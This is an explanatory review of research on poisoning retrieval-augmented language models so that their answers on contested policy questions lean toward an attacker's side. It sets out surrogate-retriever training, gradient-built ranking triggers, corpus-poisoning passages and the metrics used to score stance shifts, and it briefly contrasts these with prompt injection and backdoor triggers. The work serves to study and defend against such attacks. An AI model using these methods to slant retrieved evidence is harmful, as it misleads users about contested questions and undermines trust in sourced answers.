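# Poisoned documents that shift the opinions of retrieval-augmented language models

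## How retrieval-augmented systems answer contested questions, and how a shift in stance is measured

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. Search, question-answering and decision-support services now use RAG widely. It gives the model access to facts newer than its training data and gives readers sources they can look up. It also makes the answer depend on documents that the service's operators mostly did not write and often cannot vet.

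A poisoned document is one that an attacker has added or edited so that the system retrieves it and its text sways the answer. Much of the research on poisoning concerns false facts. A smaller group of studies tests whether poisoning can also shift answers on contested propositions, where the attacker may not need anyone to believe a falsehood and wants only to move answers toward one side. A text's stance is whether it supports the proposition, opposes it or is neutral, and the stance the attacker wants to promote is the target stance.

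The findings of these studies depend unusually heavily on how the researchers measure a shift in stance. Two of the papers use the same names for different quantities, and one of the main measures is well above zero even without an attack.

### From a question to an answer

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, put 210 contested questions to a RAG system, and one of them was whether it is wise to sell birth control over the counter. Before anyone asks such a question, the operator has run every document in the corpus (the collection the system can fetch from) through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers. In this experiment the list had 1,024 numbers. The question goes through the same model. A component called the retriever then scores each document d against the question q by the dot product of their two lists:

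R(q, d) = E(q) · E(d)

That is, the system multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products. With lists of only two numbers, a question at (0.6, 0.8) and a document at (0.8, 0.6) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while a document at (1, 0) scores 0.6 and ranks lower. The calculation does not take truth or stance into account, so an article in favour of over-the-counter sale and an article against it can score almost the same because they share most of their subject matter.

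The retriever passes only the k highest-scoring documents, the top-k, to the language model, and k is small. *Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used three. *DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used five in a larger experiment on a corpus of 679,402 passages, and Yang and colleagues also used five. An attacker therefore needs only a few documents near the top of the ranking, even when the corpus is large.

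Some systems add a reranking step, in which a second model reads the question together with each of the retriever's candidate documents and reorders them. Reranking usually improves relevance, but Yang and colleagues point out that it doesn't constrain stance, so the final documents can all be highly relevant and still argue for the same side.

The last component is the generator, the language model that writes the answer. It receives the question and the top-k documents inside a template of instructions, which affect how closely it follows the documents. *Topic-FlipRAG* uses a stock template from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building such systems, that calls for a concise answer from the supplied context. Yang and colleagues instruct the generator to use only the documents and not to refuse. The template in *DiscourseFlip* requires the generator to treat the documents as absolute truth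 even where they conflict with what it already knows. The results in this literature therefore apply to fairly compliant generators, and answers would presumably shift less in a service that lets its model weigh documents against background knowledge.

Outsiders' text enters this pipeline through the corpus. Corpora draw on Wikipedia, Reddit and news sites, and Gong and colleagues give malicious edits to Wikipedia entries as an example of an attack. Yang and colleagues also list web crawling, user uploads and automated data pipelines as entry points. Once a document is in the corpus, its author can influence the answer in two ways. The wording affects the document's retrieval score, and if the retriever passes the document on, its content becomes part of the generator's input.

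### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker can inspect the models and their parameters, while a black-box attacker cannot. With a retriever's parameters, a white-box attacker can compute gradients, which show how each small change to a document's text would change its score, and edit the text accordingly.

The term "black-box" covers attackers of rather different strength, though. In *Topic-FlipRAG*, the attacker can query the system and see both the answer and the documents behind it, which reveals a lot about which documents the retriever ranks highly. In *DiscourseFlip*, the attacker is limited to ten documents per topic, each with at most 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) meant to sway the generator and at most 100 tokens of edits meant to raise its rank. Yang and colleagues simulate the least sophisticated attacker, who only adds one-sided documents and does not tune them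 to the retriever.

An attacker who tunes a document without access to the real retriever uses a surrogate retriever, a similar model that the attacker can inspect. This assumes that a document which scores well on the surrogate will also score well on the real retriever. *Topic-FlipRAG* and *DiscourseFlip* use the same public ranking model as their surrogate. *Topic-FlipRAG* uses the surrogate's gradients to find an adversarial trigger, a short string that the attacker attaches to a document to raise its retrieval score.

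"Trigger" has another meaning in this field. In a backdoor attack, the trigger is a word or phrase in the user's question, and the system retrieves the poisoned document only when a user happens to include it. BadRAG, a 2024 attack, works this way. One of its modes resembles the opinion attacks because it selects true facts to slant the answer, but it still requires a trigger in the question. The opinion attacks are meant to work on questions that ordinary users ask in ordinary words.

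Poisoning by content also differs from prompt injection, or instruction hijacking, in which a document hides a command addressed to the language model and the attack succeeds if the model follows it. A filter can look for such commands because they are out of place in a text that is supposed to inform. A poisoned document that argues for over-the-counter birth control is harder to filter because it looks like any other argument for that position.

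### PoisonedRAG and the factual attacks

Attacks on opinions developed from work on attacks on factual answers. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who picks a question and a wrong answer and wants the system to give that answer. They treated writing the poisoned texts as an optimisation problem. It was very hard to solve directly, so they split it into two conditions, which the team's earlier version, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), calls the retrieval condition and the effectiveness condition. The first requires the text to be among the top-k results retrieved for the question, and the second requires that, once retrieved, it leads the generator to the chosen answer.

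To work, a poisoned text must both be selected by the retriever and change the generator's answer. The black-box form of the attack meets the retrieval condition by including the question itself in the poisoned text, since few texts resemble a question more closely than the question itself. The black-box attacker cannot query the retriever, which is a stricter assumption than the one in *Topic-FlipRAG*. The white-box attacker can also use the retriever's parameters.

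Zou and colleagues report a 90% success rate with five poisoned texts per question in a database of millions. Yang and colleagues, summarising the same work, give a range of 90% to 97%. The number of poisoned texts should be compared with k, the number of documents the generator reads, rather than with the size of the database. When k is small, five poisoned texts that are retrieved can make up most or all of what the generator reads.

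*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) criticizes attacks like PoisonedRAG for working only when the poisoned texts retrieved outnumber the correct ones. Later factual attacks need fewer documents. According to *DiscourseFlip*, PoisonedRAG needs 500 documents to affect 100 questions, while GARAG and RIPRAG each need 100.

The two conditions apply to opinions almost unchanged. *DiscourseFlip* defines the reach of a poisoned document p as the set of questions for which p is in the top-k and the answer moves to the target stance. The top-k requirement is the same retrieval condition as before, but the requirement on the answer differs from the one for facts.

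### Why "Should X be legal?" is not like "Who runs X?"

A question such as who runs OpenAI has a correct answer, so an experimenter can mark each response right or wrong and a defender can check a suspicious document against other sources. Neither has a correct answer to check against when the question is whether the state should regulate genetic testing. Gong and colleagues, who give both examples, argue that defences based on fact-checking fail for the second kind of question because it requires weighing and synthesis. Yang and colleagues go further by using poisoned documents whose claims are supported by their sources. If every sentence in a document is true, a fact-checker should pass it, and the slant lies entirely in what the collection leaves out.

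It seems fair to fault an answer for ignoring the other side's best argument, even when no fact is in dispute. Yang and colleagues adopt roughly this standard, but it applies better to a body of answers than to a single one. A single answer that supports one side of a contested question may simply follow from the evidence, or it may reflect the stance the language model tends to take anyway.

An attacker targeting a contested question also has a different starting point, because the corpus already holds sincere documents that support the target stance. A planted falsehood about who runs a company usually has no such support and has to compete with documents that contradict it. In one set of *Topic-FlipRAG*'s tests, about 43% of the documents in the top three took the attacker's side before the attack. The attacker can therefore promote an existing document without changing its stance, and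 the defender cannot treat the presence of such documents as a sign of tampering. The attack changes their share of what the generator reads.

This also changes what counts as success. A factual attack on one question either produces the attacker's chosen answer or fails, while an opinion attack shifts a distribution of answers that was already spread out before the attack.

### Measuring a shift in the answers

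The birth-control question shows why a single answer is weak evidence that an attack worked. Yang and colleagues added poisoned supporting documents to the corpus. One of them was among the five documents that reached the generator, and the answer was in favour. The answer was also in favour when the researchers replaced those five with a set of unpoisoned documents, three supporting and two opposing.

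Researchers therefore score a whole set of answers and look for a shift in stance. A language model labels each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. The table below lists the ways researchers convert these labels into numbers, along with the retrieval measures.

| Measure | Where | What it records | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stance variation (ASV) | *Topic-FlipRAG* | Mean absolute difference between an answer's score before and after the attack, on a scale of 0, 1, 2 | Ignored |
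| Average stance variation (ASV) | *DiscourseFlip* | Mean movement of the score toward the target, on a scale of 0, 1, 2, given in percent | Counted |
| Coverage | *DiscourseFlip* | Share of questions whose answer moved toward the target | Only movement toward the target |
| Stance score | Yang and colleagues | Mean stance of a set of answers, from -1 (all opposing) to +1 (all supporting) | Shown by the sign |
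| Ranking attack success rate (RASR) | *Topic-FlipRAG* | How often the attack promotes a target document in the ranking | Does not apply |
| Ranking attack success rate (RASR) | *DiscourseFlip* | Share of questions with at least one poisoned document in the top-k | Does not apply |

**Absolute differences.** *Topic-FlipRAG* scores an opposing answer 0, a neutral one 1 and a supporting one 2, and computes

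ASV = average over all questions of |score after attack − score before attack|

The generator in that experiment runs at a setting that makes its output vary, so the same question can get a neutral answer on one run and a supporting one on the next, even if the corpus hasn't changed. Gong and colleagues measured this background variation at 0.21 to 0.25 depending on the models, with 0.24 typical of their main set-up. Under attack, the figure rose to about 0.49. They report the difference, about 0.25, as an adjusted ASV.

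The researchers had a language model generate 40 questions for each topic before they filtered out near-duplicates. For 40 questions, a background ASV of 0.24 amounts to about ten one-step changes (0.24 × 40), where a step is a move from opposing to neutral or from neutral to supporting. With the attack, an ASV of 0.49 amounts to about twenty. The attack therefore accounts for about ten extra steps, which could be ten answers that each moved one step or five that moved from one side to the other. The largest possible total is 80 steps (40 answers, two steps each), so the extra movement is one eighth of the scale, a real effect but far less than a complete switch of sides.

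ASV alone also does not show which way the answers moved. If the target stance is "supporting" and an answer shifts from neutral to opposing, ASV rises by just as much as if the answer had shifted from neutral to supporting. Suppose an intervention made a system pick each stance at random, and the original answers were evenly spread as well. The expected ASV would be 8/9, or about 0.89, which is higher than any value reported in the *Topic-FlipRAG* experiments, with no net shift in opinion. Subtracting the background level does not solve this problem, because an attack that only made answers more erratic would still produce a positive difference.

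Gong and colleagues have other evidence on direction. They plot the answers for one topic, binge-watching, and the distribution shifts toward whichever side the attacker chose. They also state the attacker's aim in a way that accounts for direction, as the share of questions whose answer matches the target stance. It would have been natural to report that share, but they do not.

**Movement toward the target.** *DiscourseFlip* keeps the name ASV but redefines it as the average change in the direction of the target, so movement the wrong way no longer counts as success. The paper reports the values as percentages without saying what they are percentages of. A value of 20% could mean a fifth of a step or a fifth of the full two-step scale, which is twice as much. One result suggests that they are percentages of a single step. On entertainment topics, with "opposing" as the target, 36.33% of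 answers moved toward the target and ASV was 36.24%. If the percentages referred to the full scale, nearly all of those answers would have had to jump from supporting to opposing, with almost no movement the other way among the rest, which is hard to believe.

Some of the measured coverage is not caused by the attack. In one condition, a version of PoisonedRAG got a poisoned document into the top five for only 0.80% of questions, yet coverage was 4.48%. A document that the generator never reads cannot change its answer, so more than four fifths of that coverage must have had another cause, perhaps small instabilities in the generator or the labelling model. ASV in the same condition was 0.48%, which suggests that shifts in the two directions mostly cancelled out. Low coverage is therefore weak evidence that an attack worked, and high coverage probably overstates the attack's effect by a few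 points.

*DiscourseFlip* also reports a "discourse leverage index", meant to measure how much an attacker gains from each document. If r is the number of answers that moved toward the target divided by the number of documents injected, the index is 1 − e^(1−r), or zero if r is one or less. The index approaches 1 quickly as r grows, so a value of about 95% means about four shifted answers per poisoned document, not near-total control.

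Yang and colleagues use a signed score, which is the most informative of the measures but has its own pitfalls. They give +1 to a supporting answer, 0 to a neutral one and -1 to an opposing one, and take the mean. One step is worth one point, as in the 0-to-2 scale, so changes in this score are in the same unit as ASV. Unlike ASV, they keep the direction of the shift. The researchers compute a 95% confidence interval by resampling whole topics, because the five questions on each of the 42 topics are not independent.

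The baseline for measuring a shift in stance is the system's score without poisoning, which was +0.043. At the lowest level of poisoning toward "supporting", the score was +0.115, a shift of 0.072 from that baseline, with an interval for the score from +0.014 to +0.215. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence of a skew in the attacker's direction because the interval excludes zero. But the interval includes +0.043, so on these figures alone one cannot rule out that the attack did little or nothing at that level. In the other direction, the corresponding score was -0.129, and its interval lies wholly below the baseline.

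An average score can also hide the mix of answers behind it. Twenty neutral answers score 0, and so do ten supporting and ten opposing ones, but a user who asks a single question would get a neutral answer from the first system and a supporting or opposing one from the second. Researchers must also decide how to treat refusals. Yang and colleagues exclude them, along with answers that a content filter blocked or the labelling model could not classify, reasoning that counting them as neutral would pull the score toward zero for the wrong reason. This removes a handful of answers in each run for most of their generators, but up to 18 of 210 for Gemma-4-31B.

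The poisoning share in that study is the number of injected documents on a topic divided by all the documents on that topic after the injection, averaged over topics. At the highest level of poisoning, the share is 18.9%, although the 294 injected documents make up less than 0.6% of the whole corpus of more than 50,000 documents. The first percentage measures how much of the available argument on a topic the attacker controls, and the second indicates how conspicuous the attacker is in the collection as a whole.

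### Measuring a change in the ranking

The ranking attack success rate is the figure most likely to mislead someone who compares papers. In *Topic-FlipRAG*, it measures how often the attack raises its target documents in the ranking. A document can climb hundreds of places and still rank far too low to reach the generator. In one test on a public search dataset, an older method called Collision had a success rate of 93% but lifted less than half a percent of its documents into the top 50, let alone the top three.

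*DiscourseFlip* uses the stricter definition and counts a question as a success only if at least one poisoned document reaches the top five. A document that rises from rank 900 to rank 400 would count as a success in the first paper but not in *DiscourseFlip*. We therefore can't tell which attack is stronger by comparing a 50% success rate from one paper with a 40% rate from the other.

*Topic-FlipRAG* also uses top3-v, the share of the top three documents that hold the target stance after the attack minus the share before it. If one of the three supported the target stance before the attack and two do afterwards, top3-v is one third. Unlike either version of RASR, it links the ranking to the answer, because it measures how the attack changes the mix of positions the generator receives.

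### How far the labels can be trusted

All of the answer scores depend on a language model's judgement of the answer's stance. *Topic-FlipRAG* uses Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge and justifies the choice by the model's size. *DiscourseFlip* uses a commercial model from the same family. Neither paper reports a comparison of these judgements with those of human readers.

Yang and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5-mini, by comparing its labels for 50 sampled answers with reference labels. The two agreed on 45 answers, or 90%, and Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.85. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 79% to 96%. Another model drafted the reference labels and the author reviewed them, so they were not quite independent human judgements. A reviewer may well accept a label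 because it looks plausible. All 50 answers came from a system without poisoning, so the check does not show whether the judge does as well on answers written under attack, which are the ones the conclusions depend on.

Labelling errors affect some measures more than others. ASV in *Topic-FlipRAG* compares two labels per question. If a labelling model gets one answer in ten wrong at random, exactly one of the two labels will be wrong for 18% of questions, and ASV will record a change of at least one step even where the true stance did not change. These errors alone would produce an ASV of about 0.18, most of the background level of 0.24. Nobody has measured the error rate of that paper's classifier, so this is only an indication of scale. In a signed score, random errors tend to cancel and to shrink a real shift slightly. Errors that consistently favour one side are worse for a signed score,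 because averaging does not remove them.

Labelling documents poses a similar problem, but there is more evidence on how well it works. Two human annotators read 252 of the 588 documents that Yang and colleagues injected and, after settling their disagreements, judged that all 252 took the intended side. The researchers also trained a small classifier to label documents by stance, and it picked the right side for 90.5% of the injected documents. It was very good at recognising neutral texts. Most of its mistakes confused supporting and opposing documents, which is an error of two steps because neutral lies between them.

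In one such mistake, the classifier labelled a document that favoured electronic voting machines as opposing them. The document argued for the machines by harshly attacking online voting, and the classifier apparently picked up the hostile tone but missed its target. In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong and colleagues keep tone and stance apart by measuring sentiment with a separate model, which is sensible because much of the argument on contested questions consists of criticising the alternative.

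## Experiments on the retriever: making a document rank higher

Between 2017 and 2023, researchers developed ways to make a chosen document rank higher, mostly in experiments on search rankers. The later attacks that try to shift a model's opinions reuse these methods with fairly small changes.

Such an attack is harder on text than on images. An attacker can fool an image classifier by making pixels slightly lighter or darker, but words can't be changed gradually, so the attacker has to replace them. A 50-token passage and a 30,000-token vocabulary allow about 1.5 million single-token replacements, and testing each one on the model would be slow.

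### Estimating the effect of one swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, replaced most of those trials with an estimate. They attacked a text classifier whose parameters they knew, and they wanted to raise its loss J, the number that measures how wrong its output is. If x_a and x_b record whether tokens a and b stand at a given position (1 for yes, 0 for no), the estimated effect of replacing a with b is

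change in J ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

One forward and one backward run of the model give this estimate for every possible swap. The estimate is first-order, meaning it assumes the loss changes linearly between the old token and the new one. That assumption may fail because a real swap is a large step, so later users of the method run the most promising candidates through the model before choosing one.

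An attacker who targets a retriever uses the retrieval score instead of the loss. The estimated gain from replacing token a with token b is (e_b − e_a) · g, where e_a and e_b are the tokens' vectors and g is the gradient of the score at that position. For example, if e_a = (0.1, 0.3), e_b = (0.6, 0.1) and g = (0.5, −0.2), the gain is 0.5 × 0.5 + (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.29.

On AG's News, a dataset of news items in four categories, Ebrahimi and colleagues made a character-level classifier misclassify more than 90% of the items with high confidence by changing at most a tenth of the characters. Causing errors by replacing whole words was much harder. When they allowed only swaps that should preserve the meaning, one or two replacements made a film-review classifier misclassify 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Rankings were easier to manipulate, partly because a document can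 move up a place without crossing a boundary between classes.

### Collision

Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, looked for a text c that a model would judge similar to a query x although the two have nothing to do with each other. Instead of swapping one real word for another, they let each position t hold a weighted mixture of the entire vocabulary:

č_t = softmax(z_t / τ)

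The softmax function turns the list of numbers z_t into weights that add up to one, and a lower temperature τ concentrates the weight on fewer words. These weights change smoothly, so the attacker can use gradient ascent, as in attacks on images. The final document needs a single word at each position instead of a weighted mixture, so a beam search then chooses the words from left to right, keeping several of the best partial texts at each step. The next round starts from the resulting text.

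The unconstrained version produces gibberish. To get more natural text, Song and colleagues added a term for fluency:

maximise (1 − β) · S(x, c) + β · log P(c)

S is the similarity score, P(c) is the probability that a language model assigns to the text, and β sets how much fluency counts.

Song and colleagues tested retrieval with 50 query topics and two newspaper collections (Core17 and Core18). The target system fetched 1,000 articles by word matching and reranked them with BERT, a widely used language model. The researchers inserted the optimised text into irrelevant articles ranked between 900 and 1,000. Gibberish lifted 49.9% of these articles into the top 10, while a baseline built on HotFlip lifted none. Fluent text lifted 12.3%, so requiring fluency reduced the successes at that cut-off by about three quarters. The researchers had also removed the query's words from the inserted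 text, so the word-matching score did not change and the whole gain came from the neural part of the ranking.

### PRADA and PAT

Collision needs the target's parameters, which a search company does not hand out. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, assumed an attacker who sees only the order of the results. They sent queries to the target ranker, treated the top document in each list as relevant and the others as irrelevant, and trained a surrogate on these labels. On the surrogate they minimised a hinge loss:

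L = Σ max(0, 1 − f(q, d + p) + f(q, d′))

Here f is the surrogate's score, d + p is the attacker's document with its changes p, and the sum runs over the other documents d′ in the list. A competitor adds nothing to the loss once the attacker's document outscores it by at least 1. If the competitor scores 1.5 and the attacker's document scores 2.0, the term is 0.5, and the search can still reduce it by widening the gap.

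PRADA changes a document only by substituting synonyms. It uses gradients to find the most influential words and the direction to move each one, then picks the synonym nearest to that direction. It then queries the target and keeps the swap only if the document has risen. On the MS MARCO web-search data, 96.7% of the attacked documents and 91.4% of the shorter passages rose in the ranking. As with RASR in *Topic-FlipRAG*, these figures count a rise of any size. In Wu and colleagues' printed example, a document about Japan's government rises from rank 60 to rank 35.

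Much of PRADA's success seems to come from the check against the target. When Wu and colleagues replaced the gradient-guided direction with a random one, the success rate on documents fell only to 94.7%. When they dropped the synonym-and-check stage and inserted the words nearest to the computed direction, it fell to 39.6%. PRADA is therefore better evidence that an attacker with live feedback on rankings can raise a document's rank than that the surrogate closely copies the target.

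Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Order-Disorder*, combined the two approaches in a method called PAT, for Pairwise Anchor-based Trigger. Like PRADA it copies a hidden ranker from its result lists, and like Collision it composes new text by gradient and beam search. The training data are triples of a query, a higher-ranked passage and a lower-ranked one, which suffice because the copy only has to reproduce an order. The copy shared 77.2% of its top ten results with the original. The attacker then places an adversarial trigger t in front of a low-ranked passage p and tries to reverse its order with a top-ranked passage, the anchor a:

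s(q, [t; p]) > s(q, a)

A pairwise loss between the two scores guides the search, and two further terms keep the trigger inconspicuous. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Opinion Manipulation Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Large Language Models*, write the full objective as

maximise M(q, t) + λ₁ · log P(t) + λ₂ · N(p, t)

M is the surrogate's relevance score, P again measures fluency, N measures how plausible the trigger and the passage are as consecutive text, and the λs are weights.

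Liu and colleagues report that PAT raised the rank of nearly 98% of passages that had ranked between 995 and 1,000. Passages ranked that low have little room to fall, which makes the figure less impressive. Nearly 40% reached the top 100, which is a large jump for a few added words.

### Why an attack carries over to another model, and why it weakens

PAT builds its trigger entirely on a copy, so it depends on transfer, the tendency of a text that works against one model to work against another. Some transfer is expected because two rankers trained on similar data to put relevant passages first will score many texts similarly, including some that both rank too high.

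The attack weakens on the target because of how the attacker searches. Suppose the surrogate's score for a text equals the target's score plus an error specific to the surrogate. A search for the highest surrogate score favours texts that the target also scores highly, but it also favours texts with a large positive error, and that part of the gain disappears on the target. A more thorough search doesn't fix this, because it also finds texts with larger errors.

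Measured transfer between models varies widely. Song and colleagues built unconstrained collisions against one BERT model that detects paraphrases, and 64.5% of them also fooled a BERT model trained with a different random seed. None fooled RoBERTa, a related model with its own pre-training. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) found less transfer when they tested document retrieval, which Song and colleagues had not done, in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. Passages optimised for a retriever called Contriever succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on similar models such as Contriever-ms (Contriever after further training), and never on other model families. The tasks may account for some of the gap, because a passage has to outscore millions of genuine ones, while a false paraphrase only has to cross a fixed threshold.

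Zhong and colleagues concluded that black-box attackers would struggle to exploit transfer. PAT suggests that attackers can get around this by training the surrogate on the target's own behaviour, and *FlippedRAG* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to retrievers hidden inside RAG systems. Opinion attackers also start from an easier position than Zhong's team did, because their documents are already about the topic, so a modest gain from transfer may be enough.

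### From one question to many

PRADA, Collision and PAT each tailor a text to one query. But people ask about a contested topic in many ways, and an attacker wants one document to rank high for most of them. Liu, Zhang and Guo (2023) defined this as a separate task in *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*. Their method edits a single document and rewards each edit according to how many queries on the topic move the document up the ranking. This method is the closest forerunner of the topic-level opinion attacks.

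Zhong and colleagues went further and sought passages that the retriever would return for almost any question, an attack they called corpus poisoning. They add new passages to the collection and choose each passage a to maximise its mean score over a set Q of training questions:

maximise (1/|Q|) · Σ E(q) · E(a)

Because the score is a dot product, this mean equals the passage's score against the average of the question vectors. The attacker is in effect aiming at that average, which works less well the more spread out the questions are. If two similar questions lie at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), a passage of length 1 midway between them scores about 0.95 on both. If the questions are unrelated, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the midway passage scores about 0.71 on each, and a genuine passage devoted to either question can easily score higher. The mean also doesn't show whether a passage fails on some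 of the questions. A passage that scores 1.0 on one question and 0.4 on another has the same mean as a passage that scores 0.7 on both, though it may rank first for one question and be outranked for the other.

To cover diverse questions, Zhong and colleagues grouped questions with similar vectors into clusters and wrote one passage for each cluster. They built each 50-token passage with HotFlip swaps, using training questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries with a collection of 2.6 million passages. They then tested the passages on held-out questions. The table gives the share of test questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20.

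| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR-mul | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| DPR-nq | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

Contriever, which was trained without labelled pairs of questions and passages, was the outlier. A single planted text reached its top 20 for most questions, perhaps because its question vectors point in similar directions or because a dot product doesn't limit the length of a passage's vector. The other four retrievers fit the two-question example more closely. One passage had almost no effect on them, and each additional cluster made the attack more effective. With 500 passages, every retriever returned a planted text for at least half of the questions.

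The passages also worked on collections they were not built for. Fifty passages made for Natural Questions reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions about finance. The lowest figure was 69.6%, on ArguAna, a collection of debate arguments and therefore the test set closest to contested questions. All of these tests kept Contriever as the retriever, which made them much easier than tests on a different retriever.

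An attacker who wants to persuade also needs the passage to contain a message. Zhong and colleagues began each passage with a fixed conspiracy-theory sentence and optimised only the remaining tokens. On Contriever, the attack's success rate fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten. The message uses up space and pulls the passage's vector toward its own subject. This should matter less when the message is about the same topic as the questions.

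The attack failed against BM25, an older retrieval method that scores matching words. When the researchers optimised passages for it, they got texts that repeated a single common question word, and none reached the top 20. I would not expect BM25 to protect fully against attacks on a narrow topic such as birth control, because questions about it share distinctive words that an attacker can include.

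The method also requires a good sample of questions. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out that Zhong and colleagues gave the attacker a complete training set of queries. Nobody outside a search company has such a set for the whole web, but an attacker could gather questions on a single topic. In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong and colleagues average a document's similarity to questions on one topic and build the trigger with a method modelled on Collision.

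### Web spam with a different target

Web spammers had been doing something similar for years. Wu and colleagues divide spammers' techniques into term spamming, which tailors the words on a page to queries, and link spamming, which builds links to make a page look important. Ranking attacks are a form of term spamming. An attacker on a bare embedding retriever can ignore link spamming, because the dot product E(q) · E(d) contains no term for who links to a document or who published it. A service that retrieves through a full search engine may still use these signals.

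Crude spam works surprisingly well on neural rankers. Wu and colleagues overwrote part of each text with repeated query words and compared the result with PRADA. Repetition raised the rank of 93.1% of documents, slightly fewer than PRADA, and 99.5% of passages, more than PRADA. PRADA's advantage is that its changes are harder to detect. Human judges thought 85% of its documents were unaltered, compared with 88% of real originals and only 6% of documents with repeated query words. At its strictest setting, a spam detector caught 99.4% of the documents with repeated words and 19.2% of PRADA's. The detector flags excessive use of query terms, so it was unlikely to catch PRADA's synonyms, and a detector designed for PRADA might do better.

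An attacker may not need these tuning methods on a contested topic, since Yang and colleagues' untuned documents also reached the generator. Gradient-based tuning matters most when many good documents compete for a few places in the retrieved results.

### Newer attacks and newer embedding models

Recent work has concentrated on questions that the attacker cannot list in advance. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several such attacks. GASLITE uses gradients to make content rank for unseen questions about a chosen concept. UniC-RAG clusters varied questions, as Zhong and colleagues did, but optimises its texts for the generator as well as the retriever. MIRAGE works without access to the models and generates likely questions by simulating different kinds of users.

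It is much less clear how vulnerable the newest embedding models are. Zhong tested retrievers from 2020 to 2022. *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (2025) presents a black-box attack, DIGA, but uses GTR-base, a retriever from 2021, to measure how natural the planted passages look. The older percentages shouldn't be assumed to hold for newer models, which could be more or less vulnerable. Among five retrievers of roughly the same generation, the success rate of one planted passage ranged from 0% to 84.2%, so vulnerability depends heavily on how a model was trained, and a newer model isn't necessarily safer.

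### Retrieved, but with what effect?

These experiments all measure only ranking, and most use a much looser threshold than the top three or five places that matter in the opinion studies. PRADA counts any rise in rank as a success, PAT's strictest headline figure is for reaching the top 100, and Zhong and colleagues use the top 20.

A document can rank in the top three without determining the answer. A passage of optimised gibberish can push out a useful document, but it gives the generator no argument to repeat. *Tricking Retrievers* reports that prompt injection works better when retrieval succeeds more often, but this finding concerns hidden commands, which the generator only has to follow. An argument has to compete with whatever else the generator reads. Chen and colleagues objected in their 2024 paper that a complete system may blunt an attack aimed at its retriever alone. On a contested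 question, the promoted document may also displace another that took the same side, which leaves the generator with the same balance of opinion as before.

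## Experiments on single contested questions

In July 2024, Chen and colleagues at Wuhan University published a preprint that measured how a ranking attack changes document rankings and answers on contested questions. They extended the work in 2025 as *FlippedRAG*. Both papers use one question per topic. The researchers record the system's answer, alter some of the documents that already argue for the target stance, and ask the question again.

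In FlippedRAG, fewer than half of the answers moved toward the target, and the average movement was about half a step on the scale from 0 to 2. In one example with a larger shift, the system's answer strongly opposed corporal punishment in schools before the attack and supported it afterward.

### What the attacker knows and can change

The attacker in these experiments knows the question in advance and can query the system without limit. The attack is otherwise black-box, and the attacker can't see the whole corpus or change the instructions that accompany the documents.

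The attacker writes no new arguments. Each altered document keeps its original text and gains a short trigger at the beginning, so the main aim is to change which existing arguments the generator reads. Chen and colleagues compare this to the manipulative kind of search-engine optimisation. Formally, the attacker wants to

maximise (1/|Q|) · Σ I[S(answer to q) = S_t]

The indicator I equals 1 when the answer's stance S matches the target stance S_t and 0 otherwise, so the sum divided by the number of questions |Q| is the share of answers that take the stance the attacker wants. The success rate that the researchers report also counts answers that move only from opposing to neutral when the target is "supporting".

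The papers differ in how many documents the attacker may alter. In the preprint, the attacker may alter every document that holds the target stance. FlippedRAG sets a limit, which Chen and colleagues varied from one to ten.

### Copying the retriever

The retriever is hidden, so the attacker needs to train a surrogate retriever and compute triggers on it. Chen and colleagues began building the training data with ordinary questions from MS MARCO. The generator can output the context retrieved for each question, which gives the attacker the retriever's three highest-ranked passages.

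The attacker then forms contrastive pairs of one passage that the retriever ranked higher and one that it presumably ranked lower. In the preprint, the second passage was chosen at random, which made the comparisons easy because almost any ranker can distinguish a relevant passage from a random one. FlippedRAG uses harder examples, taking passages that the surrogate ranked highly before training. It also uses the order of the three retrieved passages.

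Training pushes the surrogate to score the preferred passage above the others. The preprint gives the loss as

L = −(1/|Q|) · Σ log [R(q, d₊) / (R(q, d₊) + Σ R(q, d₋))]

R is the surrogate's score, d₊ is the preferred passage, and d₋ is a passage that d₊ should outscore. If the preferred passage scores 3 and a single competitor scores 1, the fraction is 0.75 and the loss is about 0.29. If training changes the scores to 4.5 and 0.5, the fraction rises to 0.9 and the loss falls to about 0.11.

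Once the surrogate is trained, the attacker uses PAT, the gradient-based method described earlier, to compute a 15-token trigger for each chosen document. The attacker then replaces each original in the corpus with a version containing its trigger. The attack depends on triggers computed on the surrogate also working against the target retriever.

### The experimental systems

Both papers take their contested questions from ProCon.org, a website that sets out arguments for and against public policies. The dataset covers more than 80 topics, with an average of 30 passages each. The FlippedRAG experiments use 30 of these topics, chosen at random. The generator reads three documents.

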